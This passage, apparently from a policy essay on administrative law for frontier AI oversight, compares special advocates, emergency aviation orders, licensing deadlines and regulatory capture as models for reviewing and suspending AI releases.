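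Protective orders are better suited to commercial secrets. A court lists who may read a company's documents and for what purpose. Outside lawyers and experts promise in writing to follow the order, and the most sensitive documents are marked "attorneys' eyes only", which excludes a rival's employees. Readers return or destroy their copies when the case ends, and the court can punish anyone who breaks the order. In American trade investigations, lawyers for competing companies routinely read each other's clients' confidential figures under protective orders.

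Companies often mark too much as confidential, which makes it harder for the public to follow a case. Protective orders cannot make an expert who later works for a competitor forget what they have read. These orders are even weaker protection for dangerous details, because punishing the person who leaked them does not make anyone safer. A reviewer should inspect such details on an isolated computer and take no copies away.

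### How special advocates work

For many years, British civil courts protected intelligence mainly through public interest immunity, which excludes the evidence from the case altogether. This can hurt either side. Counsel's *R (the application of) v Chief Constable of C Constabulary* describes a case in which police refused security clearance to a business that recovered broken-down vehicles for them. The court accepted that the business could have replied meaningfully if it had seen the reasons, but still let the police withhold them.

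The Justice and Security Act 2013 made an alternative available in most civil cases before the senior courts. In a closed material procedure, the judge can rely on evidence that one side never sees. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, represents the interests of the excluded side. Chamberlain (2026), in *Al-Libi v Home Office*, and the UK government's *Closed material procedure* (2024) describe the main steps:

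1. A party, usually a minister, asks the court to allow a closed procedure.
2. One of the government's Law Officers, usually the Attorney General, appoints a special advocate, whom the excluded party has almost always chosen from a list.
3. The special advocate can talk freely to the excluded party and its ordinary lawyers until he or she sees the secret evidence. After that, the special advocate needs permission.
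4. In closed hearings, the special advocate argues for more disclosure and challenges the government's case.
5. The judge gives an open judgment and, if necessary, a closed one.

A special advocate can find contradictions, question witnesses and suggest innocent explanations, but the excluded person may be the only one who knows which explanation is true. If the government says that a man attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place and time, he may be able to prove that he was elsewhere. If it says only that he has links to terrorism, he cannot tell the special advocate what to look for.

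### The minimum a person must be told

The camp example comes from a 2009 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, applied that judgment four months later in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), known as *AF (No 3)*. The government suspected three men of involvement in terrorism and had placed them under control orders that severely restricted their liberty. The House of Lords held that a person in this position must know enough about the allegations to give the special advocate effective instructions. The government may withhold details and sources. But if the open case consists only of general assertions and the secret evidence is decisive, the hearing is unfair, however strong that evidence is.

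Lord Phillips, who gave the leading opinion, doubted that this rule was necessary to prevent wrong results, because good judges and special advocates could already avoid most of them. He supported the rule partly because a judge often cannot know whether the excluded person has an innocent explanation. He also thought people would resent unexplained sanctions, and that the public needs to see justice being done.

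If the government will not disclose the minimum, it must stop relying on the evidence, even if its case then fails. This gives officials a reason to reconsider what they can safely release. In an earlier case that Phillips quoted, Baroness Hale said that authorities elsewhere had found that, "if pushed", they could disclose more than they first thought.

An AI developer could receive either the essence of the case against it or almost nothing, depending on whether *AF (No 3)* applies, which is uncertain. English courts have applied it to an order that shut an Iranian bank out of the UK's financial markets, which is fairly similar to shutting down a developer's main product. But in March 2026, the High Court held that it did not apply to a lawyer's challenge after police stopped him at a port and took his phone. The court also rejected any intermediate level of disclosure (Tan, *Policing Disclosure*,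 2026). If *AF (No 3)* does not apply, the court must prevent any disclosure that would damage national security, according to 3 Raymond Buildings' *Solicitor representing Hamas refused AF3 disclosure* (2026).

Companies may also get less information before an official decides than they would get in court. LetterOne, an investment company, challenged an order under the UK's national security rules on investment. According to the law firm Linklaters, the court accepted that officials had told the company "the gist" of the risks, although it called their first notice "unenlightening".

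The EU's leading case, *Kadi II* (2013), concerns the evidence that the court itself must see. The EU had frozen the funds of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom a United Nations committee had linked to al-Qaeda. The Court of Justice found most of the reasons specific enough for him to answer, but nobody had produced evidence for them when he denied the allegations (*Commission v. Kadi*). The court therefore upheld the annulment of the freeze. *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (European Sanctions, 2013) points out that the European Commission could not have given the court much more, because it had only the UN's summary of the reasons.

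Under *Kadi II*, an authority can show sensitive evidence to the court without giving all of it to the person affected. But the court will disregard any reason that the evidence doesn't adequately support. In the Fable 5 dispute, an EU court would have wanted to see the risk evaluation that the head of export controls mentioned to Congress.

A fair procedure for AI models should combine the two rules. The developer would learn enough to give a specific answer, and the reviewer would see the evidence behind every reason that matters.

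### How special advocates have fared

The main official review is the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), by Sir Duncan Ouseley, a former High Court judge. He concluded that without the closed procedure, almost all the cases that used it would have collapsed or settled because the government could not have presented its evidence. His terms of reference excluded the question of whether the procedure should exist.

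Ouseley found that the procedure had also helped people challenging the government. The Campaign Against Arms Trade, which objected to licences for exporting military equipment to Saudi Arabia, won in the Court of Appeal in 2019. Courts normally presume that officials have acted properly, and the campaigners could overcome that presumption only because the judges saw secret evidence. A group that thinks officials have wrongly cleared a dangerous model could benefit in the same way.

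But closed procedures are slow. In LetterOne's case, the government applied for one in April 2023 and the court gave judgment in November 2024, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026). Ouseley blamed much of the delay on steps that are hard to avoid, such as searching for documents and producing two judgments. He also called for better training, staff and facilities for special advocates.

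Special advocates have been much more critical. In April 2024, 25 of them, most of those practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, told the Attorney General that they could not in good conscience accept new appointments until the government fixed the system, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024). The next month, the government replied to Ouseley's report and declined four of his 20 recommendations, including one to let special advocates attend settlement talks. It argued that these talks usually take place in insecure settings and rarely concern the secret evidence. But Ouseley had found that damages claims tended to settle after the special advocates had learned what the secret evidence was, which is when their advice would be most valuable. The special advocates who had refused new appointments were still refusing them in July, the UK Human Rights Blog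 (2024) reported.

In January 2026, government staff removed papers from a special advocate's safe. The advocate, Rachel Toney, was acting for a Guantanamo prisoner who accuses British intelligence of complicity in his torture. She had used files from a similar case to argue that the government should search for more documents, and the judge had agreed with her in December. Lawyers at MI6, the foreign intelligence service, then pressed for the files to be returned. Toney asked to be present when they were collected and refused to let anyone take her notes. Staff arrived less than an hour after the government emailed her about the collection, and went through the safe without her. One of them belonged to the team representing the government against her client.

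Chamberlain, the judge in the case, found that the staff had not acted unlawfully and had not known of her refusal, and that nobody on the government's side had read the papers. But he called the presence of the opposing team "glaringly inappropriate". Security staff had also assumed that the government could take back a special advocate's notes at any time. Chamberlain held that a special advocate needs permission to use secret papers from one case in another, and said he would certainly have given Toney permission.

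An AI tribunal could avoid some of these problems by employing its own support staff and storing secret files itself. Its special advocates would also need help from engineers with security clearance, since a barrister who is good at finding contradictions in a witness statement may miss an unrealistic setting in a test.

### Leaks and mistakes

Outside review makes leaks more likely, as officials and companies often argue, because every extra reader could talk carelessly or lose a laptop. Nobody can measure the risk well because many leaks go unnoticed, but a made-up example gives a sense of scale. If each of five reviewers has a 0.1% chance of leaking a secret, together they add about half a percentage point to the risk. For a trade secret worth $100 million, the expected cost is $500,000, which the reviewers would offset by reducing the chance of a $50 million mistake by one percentage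 point. The same added risk would be far too high for instructions that could help someone start a pandemic.

Confidential information can still get out when a government refuses outside review. Lutnick's letters to Anthropic reached the press, and reporters had more reason to look for them because the government had not given its reasons.

Secrecy also hides mistakes. In 1948, a US Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment. The widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report, but the Air Force said disclosing it would harm national security. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted this claim, although no judge had read the report. A victim's daughter found a declassified copy in 2000. It contained little about the secret equipment, but it described maintenance failures, including missing heat shields that could have reduced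 the risk of an engine fire. A later court refused to reopen the case because the Air Force might honestly have feared revealing how the bomber worked. Even so, a judge who had read the report in 1950 could have ordered the Air Force to release the pages about maintenance.

An official who has made an embarrassing mistake should not be the only person to decide whether to keep it secret. The same applies to companies, so someone independent should check their redactions to outside assessors' reports.

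### A disputed safeguard failure

Suppose a company tells the government that it has found a way past the safeguards on another company's model. Officials think the failure is serious enough to restrict the model, but the developer disagrees. Most of the relevant information is safe to share with someone.

| | When the decision takes effect | After a fix, or after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The full account of the failure, the test logs and the standard, with a summary of any intelligence | The results of the new test and the reasons for any remaining limits |
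| Rival developers | A private warning, with enough detail to check their own safeguards | The general cause, but not the design of the developer's safeguards |
| Customers | What has stopped working, whether past use put them at risk and when to expect news | What went wrong in general terms and what has changed |
| The public | Who acted, under which power, and how the test result compared with the published threshold | Fuller reasons and the reviewer's findings, without instructions for repeating the failure |

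The developer should get the full account because it already controls the model and cannot fix a problem it cannot reproduce. Officials might still withhold the name of the company that reported the failure if that company fears retaliation. But if the company is a competitor, the reviewer should know, and the developer should at least learn that a competitor made the report.

Rival developers need an early warning because their models may have the same weakness. The warning should go to a named safety team that may use it only for testing and repairs. Customers need much less technical detail but may need the warning sooner. For example, a hospital that uses the model to protect its network has to know at once whether to switch to another tool.

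If the developer and the officials still disagree about how serious the failure is, an independent reviewer could have engineers from both sides repeat the test on an isolated computer. The reviewer could then publish how often the model failed and whether comparable models did better, without explaining how anyone got past the safeguards.

After 90 days, the public should learn that the failure exists even if nobody has fixed it. Officials should follow the same timetable if they decide to leave the model available. The reviewer should set a date to reconsider each remaining redaction, so that no detail stays secret just because everyone forgot about it.

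## Speed, emergency orders and who bears the risk of delay

Some frontier models are released less than 90 days apart. OpenAI began its limited launch of GPT-5.6 on June 26, then released GPT-6 Astra 69 days later and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after that. A procedure that takes a year may end with a ruling on a model that hardly anyone still uses. But officials who act within an afternoon may not have time to check the facts.

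### How long things take

| Event or procedure | Time |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's deadline for obeying the June order | 90 minutes |
| Export restrictions on Fable 5 | 18 days |
| Gaps between OpenAI's last three major launches | 69 and 75 days |
| Judge Lin's first order suspending the Pentagon's measures | 17 days after Anthropic sued |
| The D.C. Circuit's ruling on the Pentagon's other designation | 200 days after Anthropic sued |
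| A new federal rule | Up to 240 days for White House review and public comments, plus the time to write it |

The figure for a new rule is the sum of three periods that Mark and Scher list: up to 90 days for the White House to review a proposal, often 60 days for public comment, and up to 90 more days for the White House to review the final version. An agency that had started this process on June 26 could still have been waiting in February 2027, two OpenAI models later, even if it had written everything instantly. Rules usually take much longer. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 16 rules and found they had taken about four years on average.

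Courts can move quickly when someone is losing money every day, as Judge Lin did in March. But later events made Legion LegalTech's suit over the June order irrelevant within about a week.

The threat of a very fast order can also slow releases, because developers may wait for clearance that the law does not require. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) argues that the disclaimer in Executive Order 14409 means nothing if officials can severely restrict an uncleared model as soon as they get nervous.

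### Why nobody can recall published weights

Loveless notes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 within hours of the June order because the model runs on computers the company controls. If a developer instead publishes a model's weights, people who download them can run the model offline, share copies and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer can delete the original and publish a safer version, but it cannot make anyone switch. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone leaked them online within about a week. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies kept circulating.

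Courts have similar trouble restricting information once it is published. In 1979 the magazine The Progressive planned to print an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge stopped it, accepting that some information is dangerous enough to justify a ban on publication. According to Mark and Scher, the government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter with the sources for the bomb's design, which meant the judge's order no longer protected anything.

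A later hearing can therefore help a blocked developer much more than it can help the public. If officials wrongly block a model, they can lift the block after the hearing. The developer still has the model, but it will have lost revenue and perhaps some customers, and it normally cannot recover the money because the Administrative Procedure Act does not provide for damages. If a company wrongly publishes weights, a reviewer can later find that this was a mistake but cannot undo the release.

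Withdrawing a hosted model prevents further use, but hackers keep the software flaws they have already found with it, and rivals keep the answers they have collected to train their own models. A developer that wants to publish a model's weights could first offer the model as a hosted service for two months, so that outsiders can test it and object while withdrawal is still possible. The delay would hurt users who need their own copy, such as a hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to another company.

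The federal framework reportedly leaves out open models, even though these are the releases that nobody can reverse. Officials may think that open models are not yet capable enough to worry about, but if they are wrong about one, they will not be able to withdraw it.

### Grounding pilots first and hearing them quickly

Aviation law lets the government act at once but then requires a fast review. Section 44709 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates* (2020), allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to suspend or revoke the certificates that pilots, airlines and aircraft manufacturers need. Before doing so, the FAA must normally give the holder its reasons and hear the response. The holder can then appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, and the appeal suspends the order.

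In an emergency, the FAA must still give its reasons, but the order takes effect immediately. According to the statute and the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*, the following deadlines then apply:

1. The holder has two days to ask the NTSB to review whether there really is an emergency.
2. The NTSB rules on that request within five days. If it finds no emergency, it suspends the order.
3. The holder has ten days to appeal against the order itself.
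4. A judge at the NTSB completes a hearing within 30 days, unless the holder agrees to wait longer.
5. The NTSB makes its final decision within 60 days of the appeal.

An appeal to the NTSB is a merits appeal, because the board does not have to accept the FAA's findings of fact. Under this timetable, Anthropic could have had a ruling on whether there was an emergency by June 19, a week after Lutnick's letter. The final decision might not have come until August 21, long after the government lifted the restrictions.

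The FAA has used its emergency power against a product as well as against individual pilots. In June 1979, after an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago and killed 273 people, the FAA suspended the certificate for the aircraft's design and restored it 37 days later.

The five-day review is much weaker than it looks. Congress added it in 2000 after the FAA had grounded Bob Hoover, a famous air show pilot, although several doctors had found him fit to fly. AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”* reports that in the first six months, none of the 24 people who asked for a review got their certificate back while they appealed. Six requests failed on procedural grounds, and a judge rejected the other 18.

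Challenges to the FAA's emergency orders were hard to win, mainly because the judge had to assume the FAA's allegations were true. In March 2000, an aircraft dispatcher named Baird answered an FAA question about her training and sent certified records. She heard nothing for five months and then received an emergency order. The judge called this "quite dismaying" but upheld the order, because he had to accept the FAA's claim that she could not prove her qualifications. In another case, the FAA revoked a pilot's certificate about 17 months after the alleged violations. The judge answered that "emergency" can also describe a serious situation that is not urgent. When AVweb's writer asked the judge what kind of case could win, he said it would be hard to think of any.

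AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, later put the FAA's success rate in these challenges at 95%. AOPA's *Final rule hones NTSB role in enforcement appeals* reports that the NTSB kept the assumption that the allegations are true, saying it lacked the resources to hold hearings in the time available. But the NTSB clarified that its judges may consider the pilot's evidence.

These figures count challenges to the claimed emergency, and some pilots win later. In *Dillmon v. NTSB* (2009), described by Alan Armstrong Law, the D.C. Circuit reversed an NTSB decision that had upheld an emergency revocation. There does not seem to be a good public count of how many emergency orders fail in the end. The nearest figure, from AVweb's *Reviewing NTSB Appeals in 2002*, covers aviation cases of every kind. The FAA won 63 of the full board's 79 decisions that year, and its opponents won 15.

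A high success rate could mean that the FAA saves emergency orders for strong cases, but a reviewer who must accept the FAA's facts would produce a similar rate even if those facts were often wrong. AOPA's *Acting unethically?* complains that the FAA lets investigations drag on and then seeks emergency revocation to get around a time limit on old complaints.

An AI regulator could copy the deadlines, but its reviewers should not assume that the government's factual claims are true. If a reviewer had assumed in June that the Fable 5 jailbreak gave users a cyber weapon, the government would have won automatically. The reviewer should be able to check the central fact, and five days is probably enough for one test like the comparison with GPT-5.5. The reviewer should also ask whether the harm is likely to happen before an ordinary hearing could finish, since that is the only reason to skip one.

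### What film censorship law requires

American courts have examined slow licensing most closely in free speech cases. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to Maryland's censors, who admitted they would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the censors could suppress a film just by delaying it. An exhibitor who disagreed with them had to go to court and could not show the film in the meantime. In an earlier Maryland case, the court process had taken six months.

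The Court required three safeguards. The censor must go to court and prove that the law does not protect the film. Any ban before the court rules must be brief and only preserve the existing situation. The court must decide promptly.

Mark and Scher add a requirement, drawn from other cases, that standards be clear, and think a licensing scheme for models could meet all these requirements. The scheme might not need the *Freedman* safeguards if it ignored what a model expresses, just as a city can require permits for all large events in a park. But a test of whether a model will write instructions for a bioweapon depends on the content of its answers. Mark and Scher therefore advise legislators to prepare for the strictest form of review. They find some comfort in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid conflict-resolution training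 for terrorist groups without proving that the groups were about to attack the United States.

Some lawyers think none of this is necessary. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argued in 2024 that no human writes model weights or can read them, so the weights are almost never anyone's expression. It compared safety rules to a ban on fires during a drought, which is lawful even though it also stops protesters from burning effigies. Another Lawfare article treats language models as "pure speech" that deserves the strongest protection.

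In February 2026, the Third Circuit court of appeals held that code can be protected speech if it is expressive enough, but that a company had not shown that its computer files for printing guns met that standard, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). A developer would probably find it even harder to show this about a model's weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read.

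Vagle's advice to include First Amendment protections either way makes sense even for someone who expects the government to win that argument, because clear standards and prompt decisions are useful in any licensing scheme. The burden on the government is the difficult part. Under *Freedman*, a film opens if the censor does not get to court in time. If the same rule applied to model weights, a missed deadline could lead to an irreversible release.

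The rule about preserving the status quo is more helpful. A brief hold before a launch preserves it, whereas the June order took away models customers were already using. By this reasoning, the government should have more freedom to pause a launch than to shut down a product.

### Exempting a model regulator from ordinary procedure

Mark and Scher conclude that an AI regulator could never keep up if it followed normal procedures. In September 2025 they called on Congress to make exceptions to the Administrative Procedure Act, White House review of regulations and the Paperwork Reduction Act, which slows questionnaires for ten or more people. A December revision limits the requested exemptions to White House review and notice-and-comment rulemaking. The research group that published the paper says on its page for Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) that the subject is outside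 the group's expertise, and calls the analysis a starting point.

Their argument is strongest for technical standards that need frequent changes. A threshold based on last year's hacking tests may be useless by the time an agency finishes revising it. But most of the delay they describe comes from writing general rules. Once an agency has published a threshold, it can test a particular model and suspend it without inviting public comment. It could also put the threshold in a rule and let its engineers update the test questions separately.

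Existing law is also more flexible than their timetable suggests. An agency can skip notice and comment for good cause, and agencies issued about a third of their rules without advance notice, according to a government survey cited by Mark and Scher. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit accepted this exception for a 2003 rule about pilots who posed a security risk. The Paperwork Reduction Act exempts product samples and facts that officials observe directly, so it should not stop an agency from running its own tests on a model. An agency can also ask a single developer specific questions.

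A court may not accept an agency's claim of good cause, however. A federal judge blocked the COVID-19 mask requirement on public transport partly because the judge rejected the government's reason for skipping public comments. An AI regulator would be safer with a clear exemption from Congress.

A complete exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act would go too far, because it would also remove ordinary court review. Mark and Scher probably do not intend this, since they write that a regulator's criteria must not be arbitrary or capricious. The export-control officials were already almost completely exempt from the Act in June. They acted within hours and then took 18 days to settle a dispute that a few days of testing could have narrowed.

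Congress could let the regulator issue an urgent rule immediately and take comments afterwards. The rule would expire after six months unless the regulator had responded to the comments. Developers could then object to a threshold that is too strict, and other people could object to one that is too lax. White House review is easier to give up than public comment, because it is mainly a check by other officials.

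### Whether procedure slows agencies down

The call for an exemption assumes that procedure makes agencies slow, a view lawyers call the ossification thesis. In Caputo's (2026) historical version, courts and Congress added procedural requirements when agencies' work became too technical for them to judge its substance. Caputo argues that these requirements have weakened agencies without giving the public real control over them.

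Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst found that after a series of defeats in court, the car safety regulator largely turned from writing new safety rules to ordering recalls. Recalls were easier to defend in court but probably saved fewer lives.

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the thesis on far more rules and found little support for it. In a 2010 study of federal rulemaking, they found that procedural requirements did not generally delay rules and were sometimes associated with faster ones. In a 2012 study of the Interior Department's rules from 1950 to 1990, they found that the department kept issuing large numbers of rules, most of them fairly quickly, even as the requirements accumulated.

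Richard Pierce, a law professor, replied that most of the rules the Yackees studied were minor, whereas ossification affects the few that cost companies a lot of money and lead to lawsuits. Studies that measure the time from proposal to final rule also leave out the years before a proposal and the rules that an agency never dares to propose. A threshold for frontier models would be much more like the few expensive rules Pierce described. The Yackees' results are better evidence that an agency could make routine updates quickly once the main rule is in place.

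### What deadlines do to decisions

Deadlines can make an agency faster, but there is some evidence that they also make it careless. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return has aimed to review most applications by fixed dates. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that approvals bunched up in the last two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those months had about five times the odds of being withdrawn later for safety reasons as similar drugs approved at other times. The estimate was very imprecise because few drugs were withdrawn.

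FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that the agency's own records did not support the conclusion. The authors corrected their data, which weakened some of the results, but stood by the general pattern. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues published a larger analysis that again linked approvals just before a deadline with more safety problems. They suggested the rush left less time for discussion at the end of a review.

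It is still possible that difficult drugs take longer to review and would have caused more problems anyway. The study included adjustments meant to account for this, but no statistical adjustment can rule it out completely. The evidence is good enough to justify letting reviewers, as a precaution, extend a deadline once, for a few days, if they explain in writing what they still need to find out.

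### When another safeguard is worth the wait

The balancing test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* can be turned into a formula. An added safeguard, such as a hearing or an outside test, is worth having when

(p₀ − p₁) × E > C + d × t

p₀ is the chance of a mistake without the safeguard, and p₁ is the chance with it. E is the cost of a mistake, C is the direct cost of the safeguard, d is the cost of each day of delay, and t is the number of days. The numbers below are invented.

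Suppose officials want to suspend a hosted model that is already public. Spending five days exchanging evidence with the developer would cost $1 million and lower the chance of a wrongful suspension from 30% to 15%. A wrongful suspension would cost the developer and its customers $200 million, so the exchange would save $30 million on average. If leaving the model available causes $2 million of expected harm a day, the exchange and the five days of harm cost $11 million in total, and officials should hear the developer first. If the expected harm is $10 million a day, the total is $51 million, and they should suspend the model at once. The break-even point is $5.8 million of expected harm a day.

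Officials who suspend the model immediately can still hold the same exchange afterwards. If the model's absence costs $4 million a day, a mistaken suspension costs $20 million if they correct it after five days, compared with $200 million after fifty. A quick review therefore makes it much less costly to suspend the model first.

Suppose a company wants to release a new model, and an outside review would reduce the chance of a dangerous release from 2% to 1%. The review costs $5 million and takes 30 days, and each day of delay costs $3 million in lost benefits, for a total of $95 million. If the company hosts the model, it can withdraw it, so a dangerous release causes $2 billion of harm. The review then saves $20 million on average, which is less than it costs. If the company publishes the weights, it cannot withdraw them, so the harm continues and reaches $20 billion. The same review then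 saves $200 million on average, about twice its cost.

A shorter review could change the answer for the hosted model. If testers achieved the same reduction in four days, the total cost would be $17 million, slightly less than the saving.

The formula's weak point is the estimate of how much a review reduces a small risk. If the review cut the chance of a dangerous release from 2% to 1.9%, it would save $20 million even for published weights, and the company should skip it. Nobody can reliably measure such a difference before a disaster. The formula is still useful because people who use it have to state which number they disagree about.

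It also adds up losses without accounting for who bears them. Delaying a suspension leaves the public at risk while the developer benefits from a hearing, whereas delaying a release protects the public and the developer and its future customers bear the losses. Developers therefore have a reason to argue for careful procedure when they face a suspension and against it when they are about to launch.

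### What happens when a deadline passes

A deadline needs a consequence, or a busy agency can ignore it. Section 44709 gives the NTSB 60 days to decide an appeal but does not specify what happens if the board misses that deadline. AOPA's *Hurry up and wait* complains of significant delays in ordinary cases when the board decides appeals from its own judges.

Other American laws and one proposal for AI handle a missed deadline in very different ways.

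| Decision | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|
| Emergency order against a railway | The order lapses unless the transport secretary finds in writing that the emergency continues |
| First human trial of a new drug | The trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA stops it |
| New drug for sale | The drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it |
| New industrial chemical | The chemical stays off the market, but the company gets its fee back |
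| De Mooy's proposed review of AI models | The developer may release the model |

Until 2016, a company could generally start making a new industrial chemical if the Environmental Protection Agency had not acted within the review period. Congress then changed the law to require the agency to reach a decision on the chemical's risks first. This protects people from chemicals that officials have not checked, but it also lets an understaffed agency delay a harmless product.

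The railway rule suits an emergency suspension of a hosted model. Under *49 USC 20104*, an emergency order expires after 30 days if someone has asked for a review and it is unfinished, unless the transport secretary decides in writing that the emergency still exists. An official could renew an order with one careless sentence, so an AI law should also require a new test result or another current reason. A 30-day limit would have come too late to help Anthropic in June, but a ten-day limit would have forced Lutnick to justify the restrictions again on June 22.

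De Mooy's rule is reasonable for a hosted model if officials can still suspend it later. For published weights, a missed deadline should leave the files unpublished, because no one can undo the release. Officials could then block a model by doing nothing, so the developer should be able to take the case straight to an independent reviewer, who would have to decide within a fixed number of days. In both cases the clock should stop while the developer is withholding test results, since it could otherwise win clearance by stalling.

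## Capture, political favour and unequal access to appeals

A deadline makes officials decide on time but doesn't stop them from favouring someone. They may favour the companies they regulate, which is industry capture, or use their power to reward a political leader's friends and punish critics, which is political capture. Requiring reasons and allowing appeals protects fairly well against political capture but much less well against industry capture, and an appeal that only developers can bring may make industry capture worse.

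An industry can capture its regulator without bribery. Engstrom (2013) contrasts the classic account of capture with newer ones. In the classic account, a company has much more at stake in a decision than any member of the public, so only the company organises. In the newer accounts, officials gradually come to think like the industry. If developers' engineers taught an AI regulator's staff to interpret test results, the staff could become lenient without anyone asking for a favour. An outsider would find it hard to distinguish this from honest agreement, which is one reason Shapiro's *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* treats diagnosing capture as a problem in itself.

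### How reasons restrain favouritism

Suppose officials clear a model made by a friend of the president, even though the model took over their test network in 20% of attempts. If they publish that figure with their reasons, a rival whose model succeeds in 15% of attempts can demand the same treatment. Officials can still refuse, but they have to name a difference between the two models. Officials who restrict a model to punish its developer have just as much trouble explaining themselves, because they must give a reason that doesn't also apply to the companies they like.

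The June order was not based on any published test, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that this made it hard to tell a safety measure from an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked. Some officials encouraged that suspicion. Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth celebrated the export order, writing of Anthropic's expulsion from the Pentagon that "every passing day proves why that was the right move".

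Two weeks later, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) observed that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. A developer in that position has a strong incentive to please officials in other ways. The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples of where this could lead. Officials could secretly make the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to new models before an election, and exclude the Democratic National Committee. Or a president could hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which his family had invested. The concern extends beyond the president's opponents. In September, prominent organisations from both left and right jointly asked for the federal framework's release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety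 review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

Written procedure also leaves a record of private bargains. Judge Lin had dated memos and an email to compare, which allowed her to find that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic. If officials had to publish each agreement that ends a restriction, other developers could ask for the same terms, and the public could see what the government had accepted in return. But these records help only if somebody uses them, and although a company that officials have punished will usually do so, one they have favoured will keep quiet.

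### Amodei's proposal

On June 10, two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails safety tests. He would limit this power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also called for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" and wrote that neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of AI.

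Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), released with the essay, lists several such measures that legislators could adopt. One would require the agency to ask a court for any remedy instead of imposing it itself. In an emergency, the agency could act first, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Another would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as an independent evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own assessment. The agency would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could challenge its remedies in an expedited court review.

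These protections would have been useful in June, but they mainly benefit developers. The framework mentions no right for anyone else to challenge the agency's decision not to restrict a model. If the agency couldn't rely on its own assessment, a lenient evaluator could also prevent it from acting against a dangerous model. To address part of this problem, Anthropic would let the agency object that an evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or had too little time or access, and it suggests assigning highly rated evaluators to companies at random. The Center for American Progress similarly wants court review and possible congressional overrides for restrictions, but does not ask for them when officials approve a model.

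Critics see the whole proposal as industry capture. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares it to letting makers of brand-name drugs design an approval process so expensive that generics never reach the market. Amodei has replied that AI tends to concentrate economic power anyway because computing is expensive, and that he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026).

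The framework exempts small companies. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. This answers much of the criticism about start-ups, although it would also exempt a start-up with a dangerous model. A company just above the thresholds would still find compliance much more burdensome than Anthropic would.

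### Flooding the regulator

One argument against more procedure is that it can favour the companies with the most resources to use it. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes "information capture", in which companies gain control of a decision by supplying more information than anyone else can handle. US agencies must consider all the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and the law does almost nothing to keep them short. A company with many engineers and lawyers can send technical reports, follow-up memos and petitions until its opponents run out of money or time. Information capture can happen even if officials are determined to resist pressure and the company is only trying to be thorough.

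A developer facing a restriction might submit 40,000 pages of test logs. A citizens' group with two engineers could not read them all before the hearing. Officials might then write careful reasons that rely entirely on the developer's evidence, and a court would find that those reasons matched the record.

Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, looked for such imbalances in 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic air pollution. Law students counted the outside contacts in the agency's files and classified each significant change between the proposed and final versions as weakening or strengthening the rule.

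| Average for each rule | Industry | Public-interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal | 84 | 0.7 |
| Formal comments on the proposal | 35 | 2.4 |

Industry commented on all of the rules, and public-interest groups on fewer than half. The agency made about 13 significant changes to each rule, and 83% of those changes weakened the rules. It rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule, but more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

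The counts of contacts are more convincing than the measures of influence. The EPA rarely named the commenter behind a change, so the researchers assumed that industry had asked for the weaker rules and public-interest groups for the stronger ones. The students often disagreed about how to classify a change, and they did not measure how important it was. Some of the companies' objections were probably correct, since they knew their own equipment. The EPA may also have proposed strict rules because it expected to retreat. Still, the researchers chose an agency with a reputation for resisting industry, so the process itself is a likelier explanation for the imbalance than cosy relationships.

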